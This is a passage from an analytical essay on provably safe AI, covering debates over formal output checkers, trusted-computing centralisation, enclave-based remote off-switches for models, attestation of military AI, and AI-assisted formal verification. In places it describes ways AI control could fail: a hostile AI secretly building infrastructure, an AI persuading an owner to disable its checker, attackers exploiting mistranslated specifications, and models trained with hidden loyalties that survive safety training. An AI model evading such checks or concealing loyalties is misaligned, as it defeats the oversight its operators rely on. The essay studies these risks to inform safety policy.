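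Omohundro cites bridges as evidence that written design rules work, and proposes that AI-designed bridges come with proofs that they follow the rules. A commenter replies that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and thinks he could design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attacker, but someone would still have to specify that class correctly.

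Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to find gaps in a specification, and notes that people can inspect and correct rules they can read. Both methods should improve the specification, but they can't show that no gap remains.

She also proposes limiting the AI's choice of answers, mainly to stop it from hiding dangerous effects in them. If a proof shows that a task has exactly one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so it has at most one bit of influence. If 1,024 answers would pass, its choice carries about ten bits. This is a strong defence for tasks such as solving an equation. But a request for a useful new DNA sequence has a vast number of acceptable answers, and writing a specification that allowed only one would be almost the same as writing the sequence oneself.

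### Too late or too strict

Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at finding proofs, but he doubts that it will soon bring similar progress in models, specifications and measurements, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He argues that an early AGI would only match a human expert, and he doubts that even a huge number of extra experts would be enough. He concludes that only superintelligence would help decisively, and by then it would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help sooner by suggesting parts of a model and looking for counterexamples, while human experts audit the result.

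AI has since written very long mathematical proofs, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Dickson had already accepted that this kind of progress was likely. Laboratory data makes up much of what a model of DNA and disease lacks, and better reasoning alone can't supply it.

Even if a guarantee were ready in time, it might be too restrictive. The table compares how the possible rules for the DNA synthesiser would treat new sequences.

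| Rule | What the checker needs | New pathogen | New harmless medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a list of known dangers | The list | Passes | Passes |
| On a list of approved sequences | The list or a valid signature | Blocked, unless reviewers make a mistake | Blocked until reviewers approve it |
| Cannot enter a human cell | A sound model of cell entry | Blocked if it infects people | Blocked if it works by entering cells |
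| Cannot harm a human | A definition of harm and sound models of bodies and uses | Blocked | Blocked unless somebody can prove it harmless |

Ammann accepts that her entry rule would block some helpful gene therapies. To block fewer of them, she suggests developing a medical defence against each flagged sequence and refusing only those for which nobody can find one. More medicines would then pass, but approval would mean only that a defence exists, not that the sequence cannot infect anyone.

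Tegmark wants to outlaw AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the ban on selling drugs without such bounds. The comparison better supports a limit on risk than a demand for proof of harmlessness. Regulators approve drugs that injure some patients when trials show the benefits are large enough. If they required proof that a drug could never harm anyone, they would have to reject nearly every drug.

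Another critique suggests that strict checkers will also reject many outputs for lack of a proof. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that there are limits in principle to how well correct behaviour can be specified. He reports a proof, from ongoing work, that even simplified kinds of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Like Vassilev's argument, Young's doesn't show that a harmful output could get past a checker that blocks every output without a proof.

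Hatfield-Dodds expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so a developer who used only verified software would fall behind one who didn't. He also doubts that people can stay safe by building only tools that answer questions, because someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending its answers to a robot. Omohundro replies that people can give an AI a formal specification of any problem they want solved, and the AI can return a solution with a proof. This would address the robot example if a checker verified each proof before the robot acted, but many of the things people want from AI have no formal specification.

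Ammann answers that narrow domains are enough to begin with. She recommends guaranteed safe AI for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the idea is feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann largely avoids this inconsistency because she wants to protect infrastructure that dangerous AI might attack. But defending a grid doesn't make the AI itself safe, and another commenter notes that a hostile AGI could secretly build its own infrastructure.

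Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware", meaning something announced but not delivered, and says he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong. A reader thought the word unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old. That defence is weaker in late 2026. ARIA has also cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems, which might have provided the demonstration.

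## The case that a compulsory checker would centralise control

Some opponents of a compulsory checker accept that it might work as designed, but worry about who would control it. If every computer must obey the checker, whoever holds the keys for updating it decides what every computer may run. These opponents would worry more about a checker without gaps, because nobody could get around a bad rule.

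### The dispute over trusted computing

Security researchers and free-software campaigners had much the same argument about personal computers in 2002 and 2003. An alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM was promoting "trusted computing", which added a security chip to each machine. The chip stores a hash of the software the computer starts with. It releases the keys to protected files only if the hash is approved, and it can prove to a remote computer what the hash is.

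In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson warned that whoever controlled this infrastructure would gain "a huge amount of power". He compared it to making everyone use the same bank or lawyer. He expected censorship to grow in steps. First the police would get an order against a picture of child abuse or a manual for sabotaging railway signals, and every compliant computer would delete it. Then people suing for libel would get similar orders. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had ever created on the system, including her tax return.

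Richard Stallman, who campaigns for software that users can study and change, predicted in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that programs would keep downloading new rules and imposing them automatically. People might accept the first rules, come to depend on the program, and then find that its maker had changed the terms. This applies to any checker that somebody can update, because users who accept its current rules also accept that whoever controls the updates can change them.

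Anderson had posted a first version, *TCPA / Palladium FAQ*, to a cryptography mailing list in June 2002. IBM's David Safford replied that October in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002). He pointed out that the chip could not run or block any program, and that the specification contained none of the lists of banned software Anderson described. Owners could switch the chip off, and on IBM's machines they could unplug it. Safford compared condemning the chip because it could support bad applications to banning encryption because terrorists use it.

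He was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor. But a passive chip is enough for coercion if other people act on what it reports. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives the example of banks that "required" Microsoft's browser. The banks couldn't reliably tell which browser a customer was using, so customers set other browsers to impersonate it. Attestation would let the banks check. Supporters said nobody had to provide an attestation, but Schoen replied that people would face enormous pressure to provide one if refusing meant losing access to services they needed.

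Stallman later added postscripts on how the predictions turned out. In 2015 he called the chips in PCs a total failure as a way to restrict copying, and saw no immediate reason to avoid them. By 2022 newer chips supported remote attestation, and a Google service let Android apps check that a phone was running an official version of the system, so some bank apps refused to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Private companies had started locking people out, though much later than Anderson expected. Stallman gives no example of the political erasure that he and Anderson feared.

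### A checker that its owner can override

Schoen proposed keeping attestation but adding an "Owner Override", which would let a computer's owner, when physically present, make the machine sign a false statement about its software. A remote party could still detect changes the owner didn't know about, but could no longer use attestation to force the owner to run particular software. He admitted that this would leave some problems unsolved, such as cheating in online games.

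The table applies his idea to an AI output checker as well as to the cases he had in mind.

| Change to the software | Ordinary attestation | With Owner Override |
|---|---|---|
| A virus alters a program without the owner's knowledge | The remote party can detect it | The remote party can detect it |
| The owner installs a rival browser | The remote party can detect it and refuse service | The owner can hide it |
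| The operator of an AI service removes its checker | The remote party can detect it and refuse the output | The operator can hide it |

The override protects the customer with the rival browser, but it also lets the AI company cheat, because the company owns the machine. Schoen's principle that owners should have the final say is less attractive when the owner is a company whose machine could harm strangers than when the owner is a person choosing a browser.

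The override would still suit someone who runs an AI at home and wants a checker to protect her from it. An AI that acts only through software couldn't operate the override itself, though it might persuade her to use it. The fear of central control mainly concerns checkers that restrain the owner, and an override would defeat the purpose of those checkers.

### What Tegmark and Omohundro would require

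Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy to drug regulation. A company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it sells a drug, and a potentially harmful AI would need a proof that it meets standards "agreed upon by society". But enforcement would be fully automatic, because powerful hardware would not run any code without a proof.

Automatic enforcement gives whoever writes the rule more power than a drug regulator has. An official can overlook a harmless violation and a court can excuse one, but a machine that blocks the code makes only the exceptions written into the rule. Anderson reports a lawyer's remark that people tolerate copyright law only because nobody enforces it against most petty infringers. He expected new British rules to take away blind people's right to use screen-reading software on e-books. Such a mistake would matter little if people could ignore it, but it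 could seriously harm blind readers if hardware enforced it.

The wide coverage that Tegmark and Omohundro want for security also gives the key holders more power. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then cover AI chips and the factories that make them. Beyond preventing catastrophes, they see benefits in using the technology throughout society. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro imagines contract modules that cost about a dollar each and that people are "using everywhere". Critics who warn that the controls would spread can cite the plan itself, which already includes the later steps.

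### A model with a remote off-switch

The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security built a small working example of remote control. A "custodian" owns a valuable AI model, and a "borrower" wants to run it on his own premises. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the procedure:

1. The custodian sends the borrower a server with an Intel enclave. She starts a server of her own and sets how many queries the users may make.
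2. The borrower's server starts without a model. It contacts the custodian's server and attests to the code in its enclave.
3. If the code is right, the two servers agree on an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model. The borrower now hosts the model but can't read its weights.
4. When a user sends a query, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether the user has any queries left. If so, it runs the model and returns the answer.
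5. When a user runs out, the enclave asks for more, and the custodian approves or refuses.
6. The custodian can shut down her server at any time. The enclave then rejects every further query.

The prototype counts queries and doesn't examine the answers, so it is not an output checker. But a developer could add a content rule to the same design, and the custodian would control that rule too. Mithril Security says the design keeps the custodian "always in control" and compares the enclave to digital rights management, the technology that stops people copying films and music.

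The off-switch works because the enclave needs the custodian's permission for every query. A broken connection would therefore stop the model just as a deliberate shutdown would. That is a sensible default for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but a serious weakness for a hospital that relies on the model.

The Future of Life Institute suggests the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way while keeping their data confidential. It also claims such tools address the worry that enforcing rules on computing power requires intrusive surveillance. The claim is partly right, since the custodian can count queries without reading them. But the allies would still depend on an American server for every answer. Anderson made this point about trusted computing in 2003. He imagined a future American president with one red button to launch missiles at China and another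 to turn off all the PCs there, and a heckler asked about the button for Europe.

Using the prototype is voluntary, so a borrower who dislikes the terms can decline them. A company also has an ordinary commercial interest in protecting its model. The arrangement would be much more troubling if the law banned every alternative to a leased model.

### Howard's argument about unequal access

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposes proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen won't. Regulators who insist on a guarantee will therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, while people inside the companies still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those people will have an enormous advantage over everyone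 else, including the governments meant to regulate them.

Howard expects ambitious people to respond by stealing models or by seeking jobs that give full access. He also thinks a board with the final say over who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

With a compulsory checker, anyone could in principle own the full model and run it under the same rules as the largest company. Exemptions would make access unequal. An army would probably want one, and so would a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to develop vaccines. Whoever grants exemptions would then decide who has unrestricted AI, even if the rules for everyone else are reasonable.

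Howard proposes sharing powerful models openly instead, so that the many people who want to protect society can use them against the few who want to harm it. He cites the success of open software and the experience of cybersecurity. The argument is less convincing for biology, because one person might release a virus long before thousands of well-meaning people can produce and distribute a vaccine.

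Besides openness, Howard supports regulating dangerous uses and protecting sensitive equipment. If somebody could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he writes, securing all those printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. His argument is therefore compatible with a compulsory checker on DNA printers, but not on every powerful chip.

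Later critics have attacked controls on chips more directly. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post, objects to a Machine Intelligence Research Institute plan that includes chip tracking and compulsory hardware kill switches. It calls the plan an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that it may do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues in more detail that whoever ran a strict worldwide system of control over computing power would necessarily be very powerful, and might use that power to make an authoritarian society permanent. Its author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, rejects the comparison with uranium. A government can track uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it produces, but AI chips are general-purpose, so controlling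 them closely means intruding on what people do with them. He spent months looking for a mechanism that would block only excessively risky uses and leave everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He still accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers.

### Rules for changing the rules

Omohundro's interviewer asked him how to stop a totalitarian state from using hardware contracts to forbid whatever it liked. Omohundro said he had only "initial thoughts". He had already called the technology morally neutral and said that a draconian force controlling its design could create "a terrible dystopia".

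His main answer was a hierarchy of contracts. The highest would resemble a constitution with a bill of rights, and any new contract would need a proof that it agreed with the one above it. Suppose the highest contract bars any rule that stops a computer from displaying text. If people can state this ban exactly, a proof checker can reject a censorship rule even when the government has signed it.

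This is a real protection, but it has two weaknesses. First, many rights are as hard to formalise as harm is. Nobody has a formal definition of free speech that settles the difficult cases, for example. Second, a permitted rule may refer to a list, and whoever maintains the list can change what the rule blocks without a vote on the rule. If a synthesiser must refuse every sequence on a list of pathogens, the maintainer can block a competitor's harmless medicine by adding its sequence to the list.

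Omohundro also suggested that a contract could require a signature from the director of the CDC, the US public health agency. The hardware can verify the signature, but not whether the director signed freely or whether a president appointed her because she would sign.

He recognises that any way of changing the rules gives an attacker a target, and that a single keeper of the rules would be in danger, so he prefers groups and votes. The signing procedure that Wang and colleagues designed allows this, since it can require signatures from five of seven people. But extra signers help only if different people would have to corrupt them. If each signer independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that at least five give in is about 1 in 5,700. If all seven live under one government that has a 10 per cent chance of forcing them all at once, the chance is 10 per cent.

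Signers from rival countries would be more independent, but they would also find it harder to agree on adding a censorship rule or repealing an old one.

Users may want a small group to be able to withdraw a faulty checker quickly. But if hardware refuses to run anything without an approved checker, withdrawing the only approved version shuts the hardware down. If the hardware instead keeps running without a checker, an attacker can escape the checks by triggering a withdrawal. Keeping several approved checkers in reserve would help, provided they don't share the fault.

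None of these voting rules would restrain a chip maker that could use its own root keys to sign false attestations.

### Public logs and a choice of checkers

A public log of every version of the checker would make secret changes harder. Schnabl and colleagues already propose publishing signed test results in such a log. If every user's software refused any checker that was not in the log, a government couldn't quietly send a special version to one journalist. Outsiders would have to compare their copies of the log, in case its operator showed different people different entries.

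A log works best for rules that people can read. If the new version is a neural network, its hash shows only that it has changed, and researchers have to test it to find out what it now blocks. A log doesn't give anybody the power to object, either. Voters and courts can use the information where they are free to act, but a dictatorship may be willing to publish its censorship rules.

Letting users choose their own checkers would remove the single key holder. A user might pick one maintained by a university or consumer group and switch if it became too strict. This works when the checker protects the person who chooses it, for instance from bad medical advice, but it fails when the danger is to somebody else, because a person who wants to make a poison will choose a checker that allows it. Somebody other than the user has to set a minimum standard for such dangers, which again raises the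 question of who controls that standard.

### Using the checker against those in power

Attestation could also restrain the governments and companies that the critics fear. Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs help from soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems doing the same work might not. One might even have a hidden loyalty, meaning its makers trained it to serve a particular person while appearing to serve the institution that used it.

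A parliament could require the army's AI to run behind an attested checker that blocks any order not signed by two separate authorities. Parliamentary inspectors could then confirm that the army was using this checker and the approved version of the AI. A company could give its government and the public similar evidence about the AI it uses internally, which would reduce the advantage that worries Howard.

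Attestation cannot show that a model has no hidden loyalties. It confirms only that the approved weights are running, so it would miss a loyalty planted before the parliament approved them. The experiments with planted behaviour suggest that safety training might not remove such a loyalty. The two-signature rule is more useful because it restricts the AI whatever its loyalties are. But it covers only orders that pass through the checker, and it works only if the two authorities are independent.

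The parliament must also be able to respond if the army refuses to provide an attestation. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no amount of technical AI safety work will suffice" if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. Attestation gives institutions better evidence, but it can't replace institutions that have lost their power.

Schoen complains that trusted computing treats the owner as an adversary. In this use the owner is an army, and the purpose is to treat it as a possible adversary. This use also does not require a checker on private citizens' computers.

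### How much depends on compulsion

The objection is fairly weak when the checker is voluntary. A customer who dislikes the checker can use another service, and whoever controls it can only withhold approval. But experience with bank apps shows that the choice can become less free over time. Regulators could require important services to accept any checker that meets a published standard. Anderson doubted that competition law would be enforced in time. He expected the European Union to rule against Microsoft over the Netscape browser, but too late to bring Netscape back.

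A checker that the law requires only for dangerous uses gives its controllers real power, but only over a small area. If it were required on DNA synthesisers, for example, they could wrongly refuse DNA to a rival company or a foreign laboratory, and people could die if this delayed a medicine. But the victims could still use their computers to publish the evidence and organise a legal challenge. A sound checker on every synthesiser would also stop any biological attack that needs synthetic DNA. It would not stop an AI from breaking into computers, because that requires no special machine, and this gap is the best argument for extending the requirement to general-purpose hardware.

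The objection is strongest against a requirement on all powerful hardware, because the same chips can be used to design a virus, write a speech or plan an opposition party's campaign. Powerful hardware would also be difficult to separate from ordinary computers. Omohundro said in 2023 that his small Mac could run large language models at about 20 tokens a second. Howard notes that the world has more computing power in gaming machines than in AI machines, and that people can pool their home computers to train a model. As AI software becomes more efficient, a rule that covers only data centres will miss more of what it was meant to stop. Extending the rule to homes would mean policing personal computers, which the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, quoted by Howard, calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

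Politicians have considered compulsory controls on ordinary computers before. Senator Fritz Hollings tried to require trusted computing in all American consumer electronics, but his bill failed. Stallman wrote in 2002 that proposed US laws would also have stopped people connecting older computers to the internet.

The safeguards on a compulsory checker would have to work for as long as the requirement lasted. If one faction captured the keys, it could block the software its opponents needed to communicate and organise to vote it out. Supporters can reply that human extinction would be even harder to reverse. That justifies a good deal of political risk if nothing less would prevent extinction, but supporters would first have to show that putting checkers on only the most dangerous machines and defending computers better would not be enough.

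## How much can be proved today, and at what cost

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most programs. The standard example was seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

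In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove this obstacle. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that language models suit the work because their invented nonsense does no harm. The proof checker rejects a bad proof, and the model has to try again.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude's help, is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it within a day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original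 files could not interfere. These precautions address much of the concern about flaws in a single checker.

The organisations certified the theorem's statement as well as its proof. Mathematicians already agreed on that statement, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem, but software usually has no agreed statement of how it should behave. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first specify this behaviour, and that a program's designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

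### No crashes in 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library, across 123 libraries.

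EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property that Claude proved. For an entry point *h*, it is roughly this:

*h*(*x*) exits normally for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a condition that a programmer has written into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

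The proofs are about the compiled code that a processor executes, so they hold even if the compiler made a mistake. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers, in separate tests, found a previously undisclosed bug in the Rust compiler.

Published counts of the proofs differ. Smith (2026) gives a figure of 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The proof checker Rocq verifies these lines, so nobody has to read them.

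Along the way, Claude found bugs that had survived years of testing. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists several. In one, a counter fell below its minimum and could make a decompression program write outside its own memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed versions.

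The property is much weaker than the one proved for seL4. An image decoder that never crashed but returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the specification, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, include all their supporting code in a single file, and run on a RISC-V processor in a mathematical model of Linux. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different supporting library.

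*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first step towards those more common conditions. In mid-September 2026, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began to model the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers, along with glibc, the usual supporting library on Linux. By the end of October they had a proof in Lean that covers a run of one program from when Linux starts it until it exits.

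Even a simple program is complicated in this setting. Before the programmer's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 in the simpler library. Zellic proved that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during start-up, but the proof limits what it can do before then. Leip also assumes that the processor is the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program.

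### Signal's encryption, down to the processor's instructions

Google DeepMind proved a more demanding property in November 2026. It used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to verify the core encryption code in libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on a Gemini model then wrote the proofs. Finally, agents audited the result and selected 1 per cent of the codebase for people to examine.

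One of the goals is to limit what an attacker who briefly controls a phone can read. Signal keeps changing its encryption keys, so the attacker should be unable to read earlier messages and should lose access to later ones once the two phones exchange new keys. The agents first had to prove that the protocol achieves such goals, and then that the compiled program follows the protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million for the processor's instructions. Connecting the proof to the compiled program therefore took more than four times as many lines as proving the design secure.

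The trusted base is still large. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that it includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions. That is only 0.4 per cent of the total, but three times the number of lines of C in seL4. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic components work as intended, and they don't cover the rest of the app. They would still hold if someone added code to Signal that copied each message before encrypting it.

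The team checked its specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is useful evidence, because the faulty versions would have passed if the specifications had been too weak to rule them out. But the specifications could still allow faults that nobody has thought of.

DeepMind says the verification took four weeks, and that such work used to take teams of experts years. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* adds that the company had a head start from the Signal Foundation's earlier proofs and has not disclosed the project's cost. Four weeks of calendar time therefore can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years for seL4. An unknown number of people and agents worked during those weeks, and computing power may have been a large expense.

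| Project | Code covered | Property | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | Does exactly what its specification requires | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Exits normally on every input under 64 MB | At least 180 million | Not given |
| AlphaProof Code | Signal's core encryption code | Keeps messages secret, including before and after a brief intrusion | 6.5 million | Four weeks |
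| Zellic and V12 | One x86 program | Ends in a specified way if start-up succeeds | Not given | About six weeks, including the model of the processor |

The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of how much it establishes. The longest proofs in the table are for the simplest property, which needed little human thought because programmers had already written the tests. DeepMind's researchers had to define a secure conversation, and report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

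### Why an answer in English is different

All these projects had an exact description of what a program does. A processor's manual defines the effect of each instruction, so a person can write these definitions in Lean or Rocq and prove things about any sequence of instructions, though English sentences have no such definitions.

Suppose a hospital has the rule "Patients under 12 or over 65 with kidney disease must not take this drug." Let *a* be the patient's age and *K* the statement that the patient has kidney disease. The rule could forbid the drug in either of these cases:

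- *a* < 12, or (*a* > 65 and *K*)
- (*a* < 12 or *a* > 65) and *K*

A chatbot tells a parent that a healthy ten-year-old may take the drug. This answer breaks the rule under the top formula but not under the bottom one. A program that translated the rule into the bottom formula could produce a valid proof that the answer complies. If the doctors had meant the top formula, the child would get a drug that the hospital forbids.

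Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that attempts this kind of translation. An AI model turns a company's written policy into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a customer, the service translates the answer into the same logic, and a conventional program tests it against the rules. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99 per cent.

The logical test can be exact, but the translations of the policy and of each answer can both be wrong. People can review the policy's translation once, before the service starts, and may notice an ambiguous sentence like the hospital's, but they can't review the translation of every answer because the service is supposed to save them from reading the answers.

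A check that is 99 per cent accurate would be valuable to a company that wants fewer mistakes. Suppose its chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them break the policy, and the check errs on 1 per cent of both good and bad answers. The check would stop 198 bad answers, let 2 through, and block 98 good ones. These figures apply to ordinary customers, and attackers who search for wording that the translator misreads could get more bad answers through.

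### A valid proof of a false sum

A mistranslation can also make a false claim provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from a paper by Cornish and colleagues, who test AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one such system a deliberately wrong step:

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 3² × 3ˣ = 9 × 5, so a faithful translation would be impossible to prove. The system's translation looked almost identical, but it declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on).

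The powers of 3 for these numbers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. (The *x* that satisfies the equation is about 1.465.) So the translated theorem begins with an assumption that is never true. In logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false, so the translated theorem is true and Lean will accept a proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof from the same assumption if the conclusion were that 3ˣ⁺² is a million.

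The proof checker made no mistake here, and other independent checkers would also have accepted the proof. Kleppmann's reassurance that a checker catches a model's inventions applies to the proof but not to the statement being proved. Requiring a second proof, that at least one *x* satisfies the assumption, would have exposed the error. Moon and Varshney proposed a similar check, that each rule applies to something that can happen. The second proof would not expose the hospital's misread rule, because each reading of that rule applies to many patients.

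Cornish and colleagues found silent corrections of this kind in all the specially trained translators they tested, and the ones that translated true statements best made them most often. This may be because a system that has learned to produce provable theorems tends to turn false statements into provable ones. An output checker would meet this problem constantly, because its purpose is to catch false statements.

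Tolmach and Klaus also cite academic studies. In one, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful. In another, AI models wrote program specifications that accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and benefits if customers believe they still need experts, but the academic studies support the same conclusion.

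An AI can also misdescribe a program it is supposed to verify. When researchers asked Claude to describe formally how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the textbook method from the original paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

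A formal model of a program can help people find bugs even if it is inaccurate, because programmers can confirm a reported bug by reproducing it. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, got 16 sets of fixes by asking Claude to formalise one of the company's programs. When a proof succeeds, there is no bug to reproduce, so the conclusion depends entirely on the model and the specification.

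### Decisions that carry a proof of compliance

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to decisions that don't require anyone to translate free text, and calls this proof-carrying output. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can always evaluate. An input *x* and an AI's output *y* comply exactly when φ(*x*, *y*) = 1.

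Take an invented tax of 20 per cent on income above 10,000. The rule is

φ(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* = 0.2 × max(0, *x* − 10,000), and 0 otherwise

For an income of 35,000, the only compliant answer is 5,000. An AI that proposes 4,000 can't supply a valid proof, however persuasive its explanation.

Before anyone acts on the answer, an independent validator checks the proof. The person or organisation responsible then adds a cryptographic commitment to a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time. Nobody can read these contents from the ledger, but the person who made the entry can't swap them later. An auditor who asks to see the proof can therefore confirm that it is the one recorded.

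Unlike the signed records that Jin and colleagues produce, the method from Avni and colleagues lets an auditor verify why an answer was acceptable. Its working examples cover tax, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. The car example uses a logic of signals over time, which can express rules such as "the distance to the car in front stays above 10 metres for the next 5 seconds".

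The scheme avoids mistranslation by restricting the inputs to multiple-choice selections and signed documents. It does not handle free prose, and it does not check whether the inputs are true or the rule is right. If the taxpayer earned 45,000 but declared 35,000, the proof that he owes 5,000 is still valid. The scheme would not help with a chatbot's medical advice unless the designers reduced the advice to a form.

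### Proofs about the neural network itself

If people could prove that a checking model always judges correctly, they wouldn't need to translate its judgements into logic. Researchers can prove some numerical properties of neural networks, such as resistance to small changes in the input. If an image classifier recognises a picture *x* as a stop sign, resistance means that it gives the same answer for every picture *x′* in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in *x* by at most a small amount ε.

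Even this is difficult for a large network. Many networks contain units that pass a number on if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Once we know which units are on, meaning they pass their number on, the rest of the calculation is simple. But *n* units can be on or off in 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for only 300 units.

Verification programs avoid this enumeration by calculating limits on each unit's output. The limits are sound but can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1, two identical units each output the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. A program that tracks only the limits calculates a range of 0 to 1 for each unit, and therefore a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. If the safety rule requires the difference to stay below 0.5, the program can't prove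 that the network meets it. Better methods track how the units are related, but this takes more computation, and the limits tend to get looser from layer to layer.

A faster verification program wouldn't solve the problem for a model that checks English text. Small changes to a picture rarely change what it shows, but removing "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" reverses the advice, so the model should change its verdict. Designers would therefore need a list of the changes that preserve meaning, which again nobody can define exactly. Even then, a model that gives the same verdict for every version of a text may give the wrong verdict for all of them.

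### Finding the proof and choosing what to prove

An Anthropic experiment comes close to measuring the difference between knowing a rule and having to work it out. Help Net Security reports that the researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. Each bug broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. The model had to produce an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently.

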